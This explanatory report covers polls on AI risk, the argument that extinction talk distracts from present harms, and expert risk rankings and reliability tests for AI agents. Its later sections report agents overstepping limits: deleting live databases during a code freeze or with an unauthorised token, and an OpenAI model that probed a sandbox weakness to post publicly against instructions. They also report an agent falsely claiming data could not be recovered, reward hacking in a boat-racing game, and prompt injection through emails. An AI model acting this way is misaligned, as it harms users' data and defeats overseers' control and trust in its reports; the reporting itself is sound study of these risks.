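People can fear AI in general and still be willing to delegate some tasks to it. In a YouGov survey of 1,126 adult citizens from June 26 to 29, 2026, 28% said they would definitely or probably let AI negotiate the price of a major purchase for them without human review or oversight. The same share would let it handle their phone calls and messages and reply for them. These were the most acceptable tasks in the survey, followed by deciding whether they got a mortgage or loan, at 25%. Majorities said they definitely would not let AI fly a passenger plane they were on (65%) or drive their family on the highway (57%).

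Negotiating and answering messages are also the two tasks in the survey closest to what agents already do. Among people who use AI tools at least daily, 52% would let AI negotiate for them, compared with 8% of people who never use them. The figures for letting AI choose their daily news were 47% and 4%. Using AI may build trust, as people find that the tools mostly work, but people who already trusted AI were also more likely to start using it. A single survey can't separate these two effects. YouGov also surveys volunteers from an online panel, who may be more comfortable with software than the general public.

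If using AI does build trust in it, delegation will spread as more people use AI, and their number is growing fast. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. It also found that people are much less comfortable with AI making decisions about them than with using it themselves.

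That last finding is about a different situation from most delegation to agents. A bank's AI that refuses a loan makes a decision about a customer who had no say in using it, whereas an agent sent to haggle over a car acts for the customer, who chose it and can stop using it. YouGov's list includes both kinds, and people were about equally willing to accept the loan decision and the negotiation, so the distinction may matter less to the public than to researchers. It matters a good deal for bystanders such as the car dealer, who never agreed to deal with an agent and whose point of view none of the questions covered.

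Much of the public wants a person involved when AI is used, even if the results are less accurate. When Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked in March 2026 who should read people's medical scans, 81% preferred a combination of AI and a human, 14% a human alone and 3% AI alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said people wanted the human even if the AI tool were proven more accurate. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that only 28.9% thought generative AI systems could operate in the public's best interest.

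CBS News (2026) surveyed 2,500 adults from March 16 to 19 and found that people who wouldn't want AI handling their finances or driving their taxi were also more likely to oppose the military using it to analyse intelligence. AI systems that handle finances and those that analyse intelligence have little in common technically, so people who object to both are probably expressing a general distrust of AI, or of the people who run it, more than a judgement about either system.

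### Whether agents are a separate worry

None of these polls measures fear of near-term agent risk. ABC's hacking question comes closest, and the 73% who saw a high risk may well have had the summer's break-in in mind. But "AI hacking secure computer systems" doesn't specify who is responsible. It could mean an agent that exceeds its authorised scope without being told to, or a criminal who uses an agent to hack a hospital. These need different remedies, and a company or government can learn little about one from people's opinions about the other.

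Quinnipiac does distinguish people using AI from AI agents acting on their own, but it asks about harm to humanity. That phrase suggests a catastrophe, and someone who expects agents to make frequent, expensive mistakes may not count these as harm to humanity. The two answers also overlap. If a fraudster plants instructions in an email and the victim's agent obeys them by sending money, the harm comes from both a human using AI and an autonomous agent.

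The delegation surveys have the opposite weakness, because they describe the right sort of task but measure willingness rather than worry. People may refuse to let AI negotiate for them because they fear it will overspend, but they may also enjoy haggling or expect to get a better price themselves. Those who would let AI answer their messages may not have thought of prompt injection, which the YouGov question did not mention.

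General questions about AI may also fail to show how people see agents, because respondents more often see AI as a danger to society than to themselves. In the Wisconsin survey, 40.3% called generative AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 23% said the same about the risk to themselves. ABC found a smaller gap, with 57% saying AI was bad for society and 49% saying it was bad for them personally. But an agent is likely to harm its own user first, because it works with that user's account, files or card. People who think of AI as a risk to society may not think of that risk when an app asks for access to their inbox.

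A better survey would have people judge how likely and how bad particular events would be, such as an agent buying something its owner didn't ask for. It would have separate questions about agents making mistakes, outsiders taking over agents, and agents deliberately getting around restrictions. It would also include people outside the United States. The surveys described here are all American, though the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, has held dialogues about AI, including some about agents, with people in many countries.

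### The distraction argument

Even so, the polls cover nearer harms well enough to bear on the long-running complaint, made in Nature's 2023 editorial, that talk of doomsday distracts people from the damage AI does today. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Torben Swoboda and colleagues note that critics have mostly made this case in the popular media, where it has had little rigorous treatment. The people they name range from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias and one of the AI industry's harshest critics, to Nick Clegg, a former senior executive at Meta.

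To test the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument for it in steps. Its premises are that people have limited attention for the risks of AI and that talk of extinction takes some of it. If so, harms that are already happening get less attention than they otherwise would, and people do less about them. The usual conclusion, that we should talk less about extinction, also requires the premise that this attention would do more good if it went to present harms.

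A cynical version of this argument is that AI companies play up the risk of extinction because it makes their products sound powerful and keeps regulators away from what those products do now. Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* reports that 26% of Americans in the Politico poll took the executives' warnings for marketing, while about half thought the executives sincerely believed them. But the warnings can crowd out other news, or fail to, whether or not the executives believe them.

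### Is attention to AI a fixed amount?

The argument that talk of extinction displaces nearer concerns holds only if worries about AI compete mainly with one another for attention. People's attention is limited, but the share they give to AI can grow. A voter who starts reading about extinction may take the time from football or news about inflation rather than from reading about biased hiring software.

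Jain's poll suggests that before the summer of 2026, voters gave AI as a whole a low priority compared with other issues. Only 6% listed it among their two most important issues. Some 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but nearly all of them, a quarter of all voters, left AI off their list. The remaining 2% or so held the belief and listed AI. They made up roughly one in fourteen of the believers, while about one in eighteen of the other voters listed AI. Rounding could change both fractions a good deal, but there is no sign that belief in extinction featured much in people's political priorities.

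By September the public was paying much more attention to the subject. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and greater oversight. Some of that interest must have been new, so attention to AI can grow, but the poll doesn't show where the extra attention came from or how much of it went to anything other than extinction.

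### What the experiments found

The best evidence on whether talk of extinction makes people care less about nearer harms comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, focused on its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits, and then measured how concerned people were about different risks. Because they assigned the headlines at random, any difference between the groups should come from the headlines and not from the kind of person who chooses to read about catastrophic risk.

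Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about immediate harms, such as AI systems that reproduce bias. In every group, people were already much more worried about the immediate harms. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to go looking for a convenient result afterwards, and they had enough participants that a large drop in concern about immediate harms would have been hard to miss.

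In autumn polling, after weeks of headlines about extinction, Americans were still about twice as likely to see a high risk of lost jobs as of extinction. Nearer harms were already prominent before those headlines. In a Fox News poll published in April, 63% of voters said AI hurt privacy and 56% said it hurt job creation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. When asked to choose between economic disruption and AI falling out of human control, voters leaned towards the economy as the greater worry, according to a survey described in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*.

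Polls taken before and after an eventful summer have no comparison group. Concern about daily life may have stayed level because extinction talk had no effect, or because extinction talk lowered it while the break-in at Hugging Face raised it. The experiments avoid this problem, but a few headlines in an online study are a much weaker exposure than months of coverage, and a reaction measured within minutes may not last the week.

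A more serious difficulty is that a questionnaire lets people report more concern about extinction without reporting less about bias. In AP-NORC's survey, about eight in ten respondents called human control highly important, and about eight in ten said the same of protecting workers. The distraction argument is about what happens when people have to choose between such concerns. A closer test would give each participant a hundred points, or real money, to divide among several risks, and see whether the headlines changed the division. Hoes and Gilardi tested headlines but let participants express concern about every risk. The Foundation for American Innovation did make respondents choose, though it didn't test the effect of headlines.

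### Why individual reactions do not settle what institutions do

Suppose a foundation spends ten million dollars a year on the risks of AI. Its trustees all worry about biased lending, agents that delete records, and extinction. After a month of alarming headlines, they worry more about extinction and just as much about the rest. They have to divide a fixed budget, and extinction now frightens them most, so they move six million dollars to research on it. A study like Hoes and Gilardi's would find no distraction among the trustees, even though the foundation's project on biased lending would lose its grant.

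Much of what gets done about a risk depends on how institutions divide limited time and staff. A newspaper with one technology reporter has to choose which stories to cover, and a parliamentary committee has a limited number of hearing days. A company's safety team may have to choose between testing for a takeover and testing whether its shopping agent respects a spending limit. The few people who make these choices may not share the public's priorities, and their decisions depend on donors, rivals and elections as well as their own worries. So the average citizen's reaction to a headline is weak evidence of what these decision-makers will do. The same limit applies to other studies of individuals, such as the tests of messages about AI risk that Trippenbach and colleagues ran with 1,063 people.

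Alarm about extinction could also lead institutions to address nearer risks. A government might respond by setting up an office to inspect AI systems, and its inspectors might then discover that an ordinary email agent obeys instructions planted by strangers. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 91% thought guardrails at least somewhat important. Those majorities are far larger than the share who think extinction likely in any poll, so they must include many people who want the standards for other reasons. Whether the standards would help those people depends on which harms they cover, since a rule that applies only to disasters with mass casualties would not help someone whose agent has emptied a bank account.

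Polls are a small example of how institutions divide limited attention, because each question on a survey takes the place of another. Within about a month, ABC, Quinnipiac and Politico all asked about the end of humanity. They also asked about jobs, data centres and the pace of development, but none of the results they reported was about an agent spending its user's money by mistake or leaking a private message. This shows that polls can omit a subject without anyone caring less about it. It is only weak evidence for the distraction argument, since the pollsters did ask about several present harms and might not have thought to ask about agents' mistakes in a calmer month either.

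Agents also fit awkwardly into an argument that sets present harms against future ones. Bias in a lending system and human extinction are separate stories, but an agent's break-in can be reported as either a present harm or a warning about extinction. People who fear extinction have a reason to publicise such a break-in, so their warnings may have brought the summer's incident more attention than it would have had as a story about computer security. If so, the extra attention goes mainly to incidents that look like a machine rebelling, and not to errors such as misreading a cancellation and booking the wrong flight. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did not test this, because they compared catastrophe with immediate harms as a group, without separating dramatic incidents from mundane ones.

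Finally, if institutions had shifted attention from nearer risks to extinction, whether that was a mistake would depend on how likely and how serious each risk is. Evidence of the shift would not show that the risk of extinction is small. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten will not be persuaded by hearing that preventing it takes money from other work. The distraction argument is therefore strongest when it comes with independent reasons to think extinction unlikely, and it then depends mostly on those reasons.

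## How experts describe and rank the risks of agents

Researchers began listing the risks of agents before most people had heard of agents. In early 2023, when AutoGPT was new, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) argued in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* that people should work out the likely harms before they happen. They were writing for researchers on fairness and accountability in computing, who had mostly studied software that makes decisions about people, such as who gets a loan. In 2023 those researchers and the people worried about extinction were mostly arguing with each other, but some of the paper's ideas are more familiar from the debate about extinction, and one of its 22 authors was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

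### Four marks of agency

Chan and colleagues name four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination. Underspecification is the degree to which the system can achieve a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a person in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it behaves as if it were built to achieve one measurable objective. Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another, or predictions far into the future.

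Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, chooses the papers, reads them and writes the review. A more agentic system needs only the subject and does the rest. This saves a lot of work, but the person no longer decides which papers are relevant.

All four marks are present when a passenger tells an agent to "get my money back" from an airline. The passenger doesn't specify a method, the bank card lets the agent act directly, the refund is a measurable objective, and each booking or cancellation affects what the agent does next.

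Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy, which they define as running for a long time without a human operator. They call many factory robots autonomous but not agentic, because the robots stay inside the factory and affect only the product they are making. They also distinguish agency from bugs. A system can work exactly as its makers built it and still reach its goal in a way they never wanted. In one example of what researchers call reward hacking, an AI system that learned to maximise its score in a boat-racing video game left the course and drove in circles, collecting points without finishing the race.

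Chan and colleagues argue that calling software an "agent" doesn't excuse the people who made it, because agency in their sense carries no moral responsibility. They think a company can be liable for damage its agents do, just as an employer can be liable for carelessly hiring an employee who does damage.

The harms they expected were mostly slow and spread across society. They cited evidence that one rent-setting algorithm may have pushed up housing costs across the United States, although no single rent decision looked important. They also worried that organisations would hand over one function after another until nobody could explain how important decisions were made, or that power would collect in the few companies able to build the best systems. They expected some harms that nobody had identified yet. For example, an agent might seek money or influence because these help with almost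 any goal. They acknowledged that the evidence for this was thin, since further training had made a language model more likely to express such aims, which is different from acting on them.

The paper has no heading for an outsider taking over someone's agent, or for an agent wrecking its own user's files. It did better at predicting how companies would behave. Chan and colleagues addressed the objection that unreliable agents would never be widely deployed. They answered that investment and hype were stronger than that barrier, and that limitations would be "surpassed or ignored in the pressure to deploy". That forecast has held up, at least for coding agents.

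### The argument against full autonomy

The best-known argument for a firm limit comes from Mitchell and colleagues, whose scale of autonomy runs from a model with no effect on a program to one that writes and runs its own code. All four authors worked at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into 17 months later. Their argument can be set out in five premises:

1. The language models inside agents make mistakes and behave inconsistently at every level of autonomy.
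2. Each step up the scale moves some control from people to the system.
3. The more control the system has, the more harm can follow from its mistakes or from an attacker's instructions.
4. Autonomy has benefits, but no clear benefit depends on making it complete.
5. People who keep some control can catch errors that an automated system would miss.

They conclude that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, and that agents with partial autonomy offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

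The first two premises are hard to dispute. For the third and fourth, Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news stories, and grouped them under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They then judged how each value fares as autonomy increases. They found that more autonomy increases the risks to privacy, security and safety, while it increases both the benefits and the risks for efficiency and helpfulness to the user.

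The paper's argument is based on how harm could happen, and much of it is persuasive. For example, an agent without access to a bank account can't take money from it. But accidents may not rise steadily with autonomy in practice, because developers can give the most freedom to the agents that have proved most reliable. Settling this would require a count of accidents at each level of autonomy, which the paper doesn't have.

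The fourth premise is the weakest. According to the paper's own analysis, agents become more helpful with every step up the scale, and very autonomous ones might find solutions to environmental problems that people had missed. So full autonomy seems to have some benefit. Mitchell and colleagues may mean that the last step adds too little benefit to justify its risks. They could well be right, but showing this requires weighing the benefits against the risks, and they mostly list them.

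Mitchell and colleagues do consider why some people want fully autonomous AI. Some think it would help explain human intelligence or make up for human error. Others hope that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) could help solve climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even over a system like that. This repeats their conclusion more than it defends it, since a supporter of full autonomy could reply that human control would limit what the system could achieve.

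### Two objections: weak approval and bounded freedom

The fifth premise depends on people noticing errors, and they often don't. In Anthropic's study of approval prompts, paid testers caught about one dangerous command in seven. Chan and colleagues cite 2016 research in which people in an emergency followed a robot into further danger, apparently because they assumed its designers were competent. An agent that asks permission for everything may therefore be almost fully autonomous in practice if its user always clicks "approve".

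Approval is therefore not enough on its own, but it is still worth keeping. Catching one dangerous command in seven is better than catching none, unless the developer has removed other safeguards because a person is supposed to be checking. Mitchell and colleagues also want reliable ways to override an agent and better methods of verifying that it stays within its limits, neither of which depends on a user reading every prompt.

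The other objection is that developers don't have to supervise each step to limit the damage an agent can do. A company could let an agent work all night on a copy of its database, with no access to the original and no way to send email. A person could give a shopping agent a prepaid card with $50 on it. These agents would have plenty of freedom, but their worst mistakes would do fairly little damage.

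Mitchell and colleagues could accept all of this. They oppose only agents that can run code beyond the constraints set for them, not an agent that actually cannot leave its test environment. This limit makes their position easier to defend, but also much narrower than the title *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* suggests. Few companies would say publicly that they want an agent with no constraints.

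The disagreement is then about whether constraints hold. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that they do, because an agent that can write new code might create security breaches that its developers never foresaw, or devise a way around a safeguard. How much danger people see in an agent working unsupervised inside a sealed environment depends on whether they expect it to find a way out. Testing particular environments can tell us more about whether constraints hold than a general argument about autonomy can.

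### How the lists sort the risks

Later lists cover more risks but sort them in different ways. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, a review led by Yoshua Bengio, sorts them mainly by cause, separating malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks that come from AI's wider effects on society. OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common security weaknesses in software, sorts its top ten risks for agents mainly by technical fault. Its entries include hijacked goals, misused tools, and poisoned memory, meaning false information planted in the notes an agent keeps.

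The AI Risk Repository, a project at MIT, combined 74 earlier frameworks containing 1,725 risks. Its 24 categories sort risks by different criteria, such as what criminals do ("fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation"), who loses out ("unequal performance across groups"), and what is wrong with the system ("lack of capability or robustness").

| Source | Examples of its headings | Sorts mainly by |
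|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Delayed harms to society, collective loss of power, harms not yet identified | Victim, usually a group or a whole society |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Privacy, safety, security, trust | Victim, according to what people stand to lose |
| International AI Safety Report | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | Cause |
| OWASP list for agents | Hijacked goals, misused tools, poisoned memory | Technical fault |
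| AI Risk Repository | Malicious actors, discrimination, system failures | A mixture of all three |

Suppose a criminal sends a company an email containing hidden instructions, and the company's agent obeys them by sending out a customer's medical records. A list sorted by cause would include this under malicious use, though it is arguably a malfunction too. OWASP classifies it as a hijacked goal, which is the most useful description for the engineer who has to prevent it from happening again. Mitchell and colleagues would put it under privacy and security, which makes it clearer that the person harmed is a customer who may never have heard of the agent.

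All of these descriptions can be correct, so adding up incidents from different lists would count some of them twice. The general lists also spread the risks of agents across categories that cover other AI systems. In the AI Risk Repository, only the "multi-agent risks" category has agents in its name. A case of an agent deleting files could fall under unreliable systems or misaligned goals, depending on why the agent deleted them.

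Knowing the possible faults of agents doesn't much help customers who can't find out which products have them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) gathered information on 30 widely used agents under six headings, including evaluation, safety, and autonomy and control. It found that most developers publish little about their agents' safety or how they tested it. A developer may have run careful tests and kept the results private, so a lack of published results doesn't prove that a product is dangerous. But customers can't distinguish that developer from one that ran no tests.

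### A ranking by 272 experts

The largest attempt to rank these risks is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

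The experts considered the 24 risks in the AI Risk Repository over the five years to late 2030. Each expert estimated severity only for the risks they said they knew about. For each of these, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They did this once assuming that organisations and governments add no new protections ("business as usual"), and once assuming that these organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

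| Risk | Average severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual | Chance of catastrophic harm, pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

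These were the five most severe risks, but their order means very little because only 0.05 points separate the first from the fifth and the confidence intervals are wide. For weapons and cyberattacks, the interval for the chance of catastrophe runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. Some of the risks also contribute to others. For example, competitive dynamics, in which companies or countries race to release AI before it is safe, could easily lead to cyberattacks or to systems with dangerous capabilities.

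Agents could be involved in most of the top five, but three other categories describe their failures more directly. The experts put the chance of catastrophe from AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with people's at about 17% under business as usual and 9% with pragmatic efforts. They put the chance between 5% and 10% with pragmatic efforts for both unreliable systems and risks from interacting agents. None of the three categories was in the top five for average severity.

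Misaligned goals had a higher chance of catastrophe than false information but a lower average severity. The average includes every level of harm, so a risk that usually causes substantial damage can have a higher average than one that usually causes little but occasionally causes a disaster.

### What the experts had in mind

Saeri and colleagues published some of the experts' written comments, which suggest that people rating the same risk were sometimes thinking of different things. One expert described a coding agent that deletes a table from a live database while carrying out its own plan, and counted this as a misaligned goal because that step conflicted with what the user wanted. Another expert could reasonably have called it an unreliable system. According to a summary shown to the panel, another view was that AI systems have no goals of their own and that any harm comes from the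 human values built into them.

One panel member expected trouble from many narrow agents, each pursuing something like profit or user engagement, more than from one superintelligent system. The expert thought these agents would cause a lot of moderate damage and spread the estimates accordingly. Someone who imagined a single superintelligence might have put most of the probability at the two extremes. Averaging these answers combines two quite different accounts of how AI goes wrong into one number.

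Interacting agents caused similar problems. One expert described them more as a catalyst that worsens other risks than as a separate risk. Another feared that society would come to depend on millions of agents whose combined behaviour nobody had planned, and that people would then be unable to switch them off to find out what had gone wrong. The researchers chose these comments partly because several experts shared the views in them, but didn't report how many held each view.

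### Why the catastrophes are not extinctions

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. This result is listed first among the main findings on the project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. "Catastrophic" here need not mean the end of humanity.

On the study's scale, harm is catastrophic if it involves more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm that is harder to measure, such as the global collapse of democracy. If faulty agents disrupted payments at banks in several countries and caused $100 billion in losses, that would be a catastrophe even if nobody died. That sum is less than a thousandth of what the world economy produces in a year.

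The top level also includes threats to humanity's existence, and the experts gave one percentage for the whole level, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities refers to extinction and how much to very expensive accidents. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test, because estimates of some existing damage, such as that from cybercrime, were already higher. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion falls between "severe" and "catastrophic".

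Estimates that use a stricter definition are far lower. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least around 800 million people. Participants put the chance of one by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. In one tournament, forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. The stricter definition probably explains much of the difference. Who was asked may also matter, because specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting do.

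The 18 figures also can't be combined into the chance of at least one catastrophe, which the study did not estimate. The risks overlap, since one cyberattack could involve dangerous capabilities, misaligned goals and a race between companies. With a 10% chance for each risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if they always happened together.

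One expert also asked whether to count all the harm or only the harm that would not have happened without AI. Hacking was already causing billions of dollars of damage before criminals had agents. If an agent carries out an attack that a person would otherwise have made, the total damage may be the same. Experts who counted all of it would give higher figures than experts who counted only the increase.

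The averages may be more useful than the headline for judging near-term agent risks. A score of about 3.5 lies between "substantial" harm, which covers 1 to 99 deaths or $1 million to $100 million in losses, and "severe" harm, which goes up to a million deaths or $10 billion. Many of the harms today's agents could plausibly cause fall in or below that range. A small company's loss of its database might count as only "minor" harm on this scale, even if it puts the company out of business.

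### Who was on the panel

To qualify, experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risks or governance. The researchers invited 826 people they found through a database of specialists and recommendations, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other respondents came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form.

Experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may well be more worried than those who ignore the invitation. The experts also rated only their own specialities, which could push the figures up further, because someone who has spent years studying cyberattacks probably thinks they matter. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Of the experts who gave the relevant details, 79% were from Europe or North America and 45% worked at universities. Only nine people worked at leading AI companies,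 so few panel members had inside knowledge of the newest systems, but few had a financial interest in playing down the dangers.

The panel finished before the break-ins of summer 2026, so its members might now answer differently about misaligned goals or interacting agents, though it isn't clear by how much. Some already expected agents to be capable of serious cyberattacks before 2030, so the news of the break-ins may have surprised them less than it did the public.

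All the experts, whatever their speciality, also chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, at 26.8%. The American public gave a similar answer in the ABC poll, where hacking ranked first. Overreliance and unsafe use of AI came eighth in the experts' vote but only twentieth for severity. This may be partly because the severity scale has columns for deaths, money, privacy and civil rights, but none for people gradually trusting their agents too much and losing the ability to notice when something is wrong.

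## Errors and actions beyond the instructions in ordinary use

Agents can do serious damage without a criminal running them or an outsider planting instructions for them to read. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. The project was under a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). It then told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data by returning the system to an earlier state, but this worked when he tried it himself.

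A year later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a failure inside the company. OpenAI had set a new model to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the model found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which tell entrants to submit their work publicly on GitHub. It was running in a sandbox, an environment that should have blocked outside access. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted its work.

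### Three ways to go wrong

An agent may do a task badly, do what someone said instead of what they meant, or go beyond what it was authorised to do in order to finish.

The simplest of these problems is an agent doing a task badly. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that an agent running on Claude also deleted a year of the professor's lecture notes. The request was clear, and the agent needed access to the files to carry it out, but it botched the work.

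Taking a request too literally can be just as destructive. Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, an online community for data and AI workers, was using Claude Code to move one website onto the same infrastructure as another. He noticed that a tracking file was missing and uploaded it. The file listed everything that Terraform, a tool for setting up servers, was managing, and Grigorev meant it as a guide to what already existed. According to Blaze Media's *Rogue AI's sudden disobedience wipes companies' data*, the agent ran Terraform's "destroy" command, which removes everything on the list. The command worked as designed, but this wasn't what Grigorev wanted. How much of this was literal obedience and how much was a mistake depends on the exact wording of his requests.

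Software practitioners describe milder versions of the same problem. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several recalled agents that did more than they expected, though only inside the workspace they had opened to the agent. Permission to edit a folder doesn't specify how much of it the agent should change.

OpenAI's GitHub case is the clearest example of an agent exceeding its authorised scope, because the model disobeyed an explicit instruction not to post publicly and got around a technical barrier against doing so. Unlike the break-ins of the same summer, it did no damage to another organisation's systems. The Replit agent also exceeded its scope when it deleted data from the live database during a freeze, when it was technically able to make changes but not authorised to.

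In the best-documented case of 2026, an agent went beyond its instructions and also made a simple mistake. On April 24, the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task for PocketOS, whose software handles bookings and payments for car rental companies, when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reports, based on founder Jer Crane's account, that the agent found an access token (a kind of password for programs) elsewhere in the system and used it to run a deletion command. The command erased the live database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the command would affect only "staging", the part of a system programmers use for testing.

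If that guess had been right, the agent would still have used a token that nobody had given it for the job. But PocketOS would have lost only some test data, and Crane would probably have had no reason to make the incident public. Incidents like this one become public because of the damage they cause, so they are a poor guide to how often agents exceed their scope without consequences.

The apologies that agents write after an error are weak evidence of what went wrong, though they make good headlines. A log of the agent's commands is better evidence. A model writes the apology in reply to an upset user, based on the text of the conversation, and may have no reliable access to whatever led to the earlier action. The Replit agent said it had panicked, and it had also falsely claimed that recovery was impossible.

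No one knows how common these failures are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved, but Cyera sells protection against such damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many tasks agents finished without trouble.

### Small error rates over long tasks

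If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes *n* steps without an error with probability *pⁿ*.

| Success rate per step | All 10 steps succeed | All 100 steps succeed | All 1,000 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent's chance of completing a task without error depends almost entirely on the expected number of errors, which is the number of steps multiplied by the error rate per step. When one error is expected, the chance of a flawless run is about 37%. A task ten times as long therefore needs one-tenth the error rate to have the same chance of a flawless run.

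Real errors are correlated, which can greatly change how often an agent succeeds. Suppose an agent understands the job in nine runs out of ten and makes no errors in those runs. In the remaining run, it misunderstands the job and gets one step in ten wrong. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, but about 90% of its 100-step runs succeed, compared with 37% if errors were independent. The bad runs are worse, though, with about ten errors each. Those errors are also consistent with each other because they follow from the same misunderstanding, so the agent is less likely to notice that anything is wrong. A second copy of the same model checking the work might well misunderstand the job in the same way.

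Errors can also become more likely as a task goes on. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them specifically to remember helped them follow the instructions for longer. If the error rate rises during a task, measuring it on short tasks will underestimate the risk of long ones.

An agent that catches and repairs nine out of ten of its errors cuts a 1% error rate to an effective 0.1%, which raises its success rate over 100 independent steps from 37% to 90%. Programming suits this kind of recovery well, because failed tests often reveal that the agent has broken something. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) still listed recovering from basic errors in longer workflows as something leading systems struggle with.

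But some errors can't be repaired, such as deleting the only copy of a file. Suppose one error in ten is of this kind and the agent fixes all the others. With the same 1% error rate, it will still make an irreparable error in about 10% of 100-step runs.

### What the reliability tests found

Developers usually report the share of test tasks an agent completes, which gives little information about how it fails. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. They divide reliability into four dimensions and measure these with 12 metrics.

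| Dimension | What it means | How the researchers tested it | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The agent gets similar results each time it repeats a task | Five runs of every task | Low for all models, and larger models are often no better than smaller ones |
| Robustness | The agent copes with changed conditions | Failing tools, altered data formats, reworded instructions | Most models handle failing tools well, but rewording still trips up many of them |
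| Predictability | The agent's confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong | The agent rates its own confidence after finishing | Average confidence is closer to the truth than it was, but often fails to pick out the wrong answers |
| Safety | The agent rarely breaks rules, and does little harm when it does | A language model reviews the record of each run | Newer models break fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds are the most common violation |

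Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. The second set, from a test called τ-bench, simulates customer service at an airline. It included only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months. Overall reliability, an average of every dimension of reliability except safety, improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA.

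A company that uses agents has good reason to care whether their errors are predictable. Two agents might each handle 80% of refund requests correctly. One fails whenever a booking has more than one passenger, so the company can send those bookings to its staff. The other fails on a random fifth of requests, so the company has to check all of them or accept the errors.

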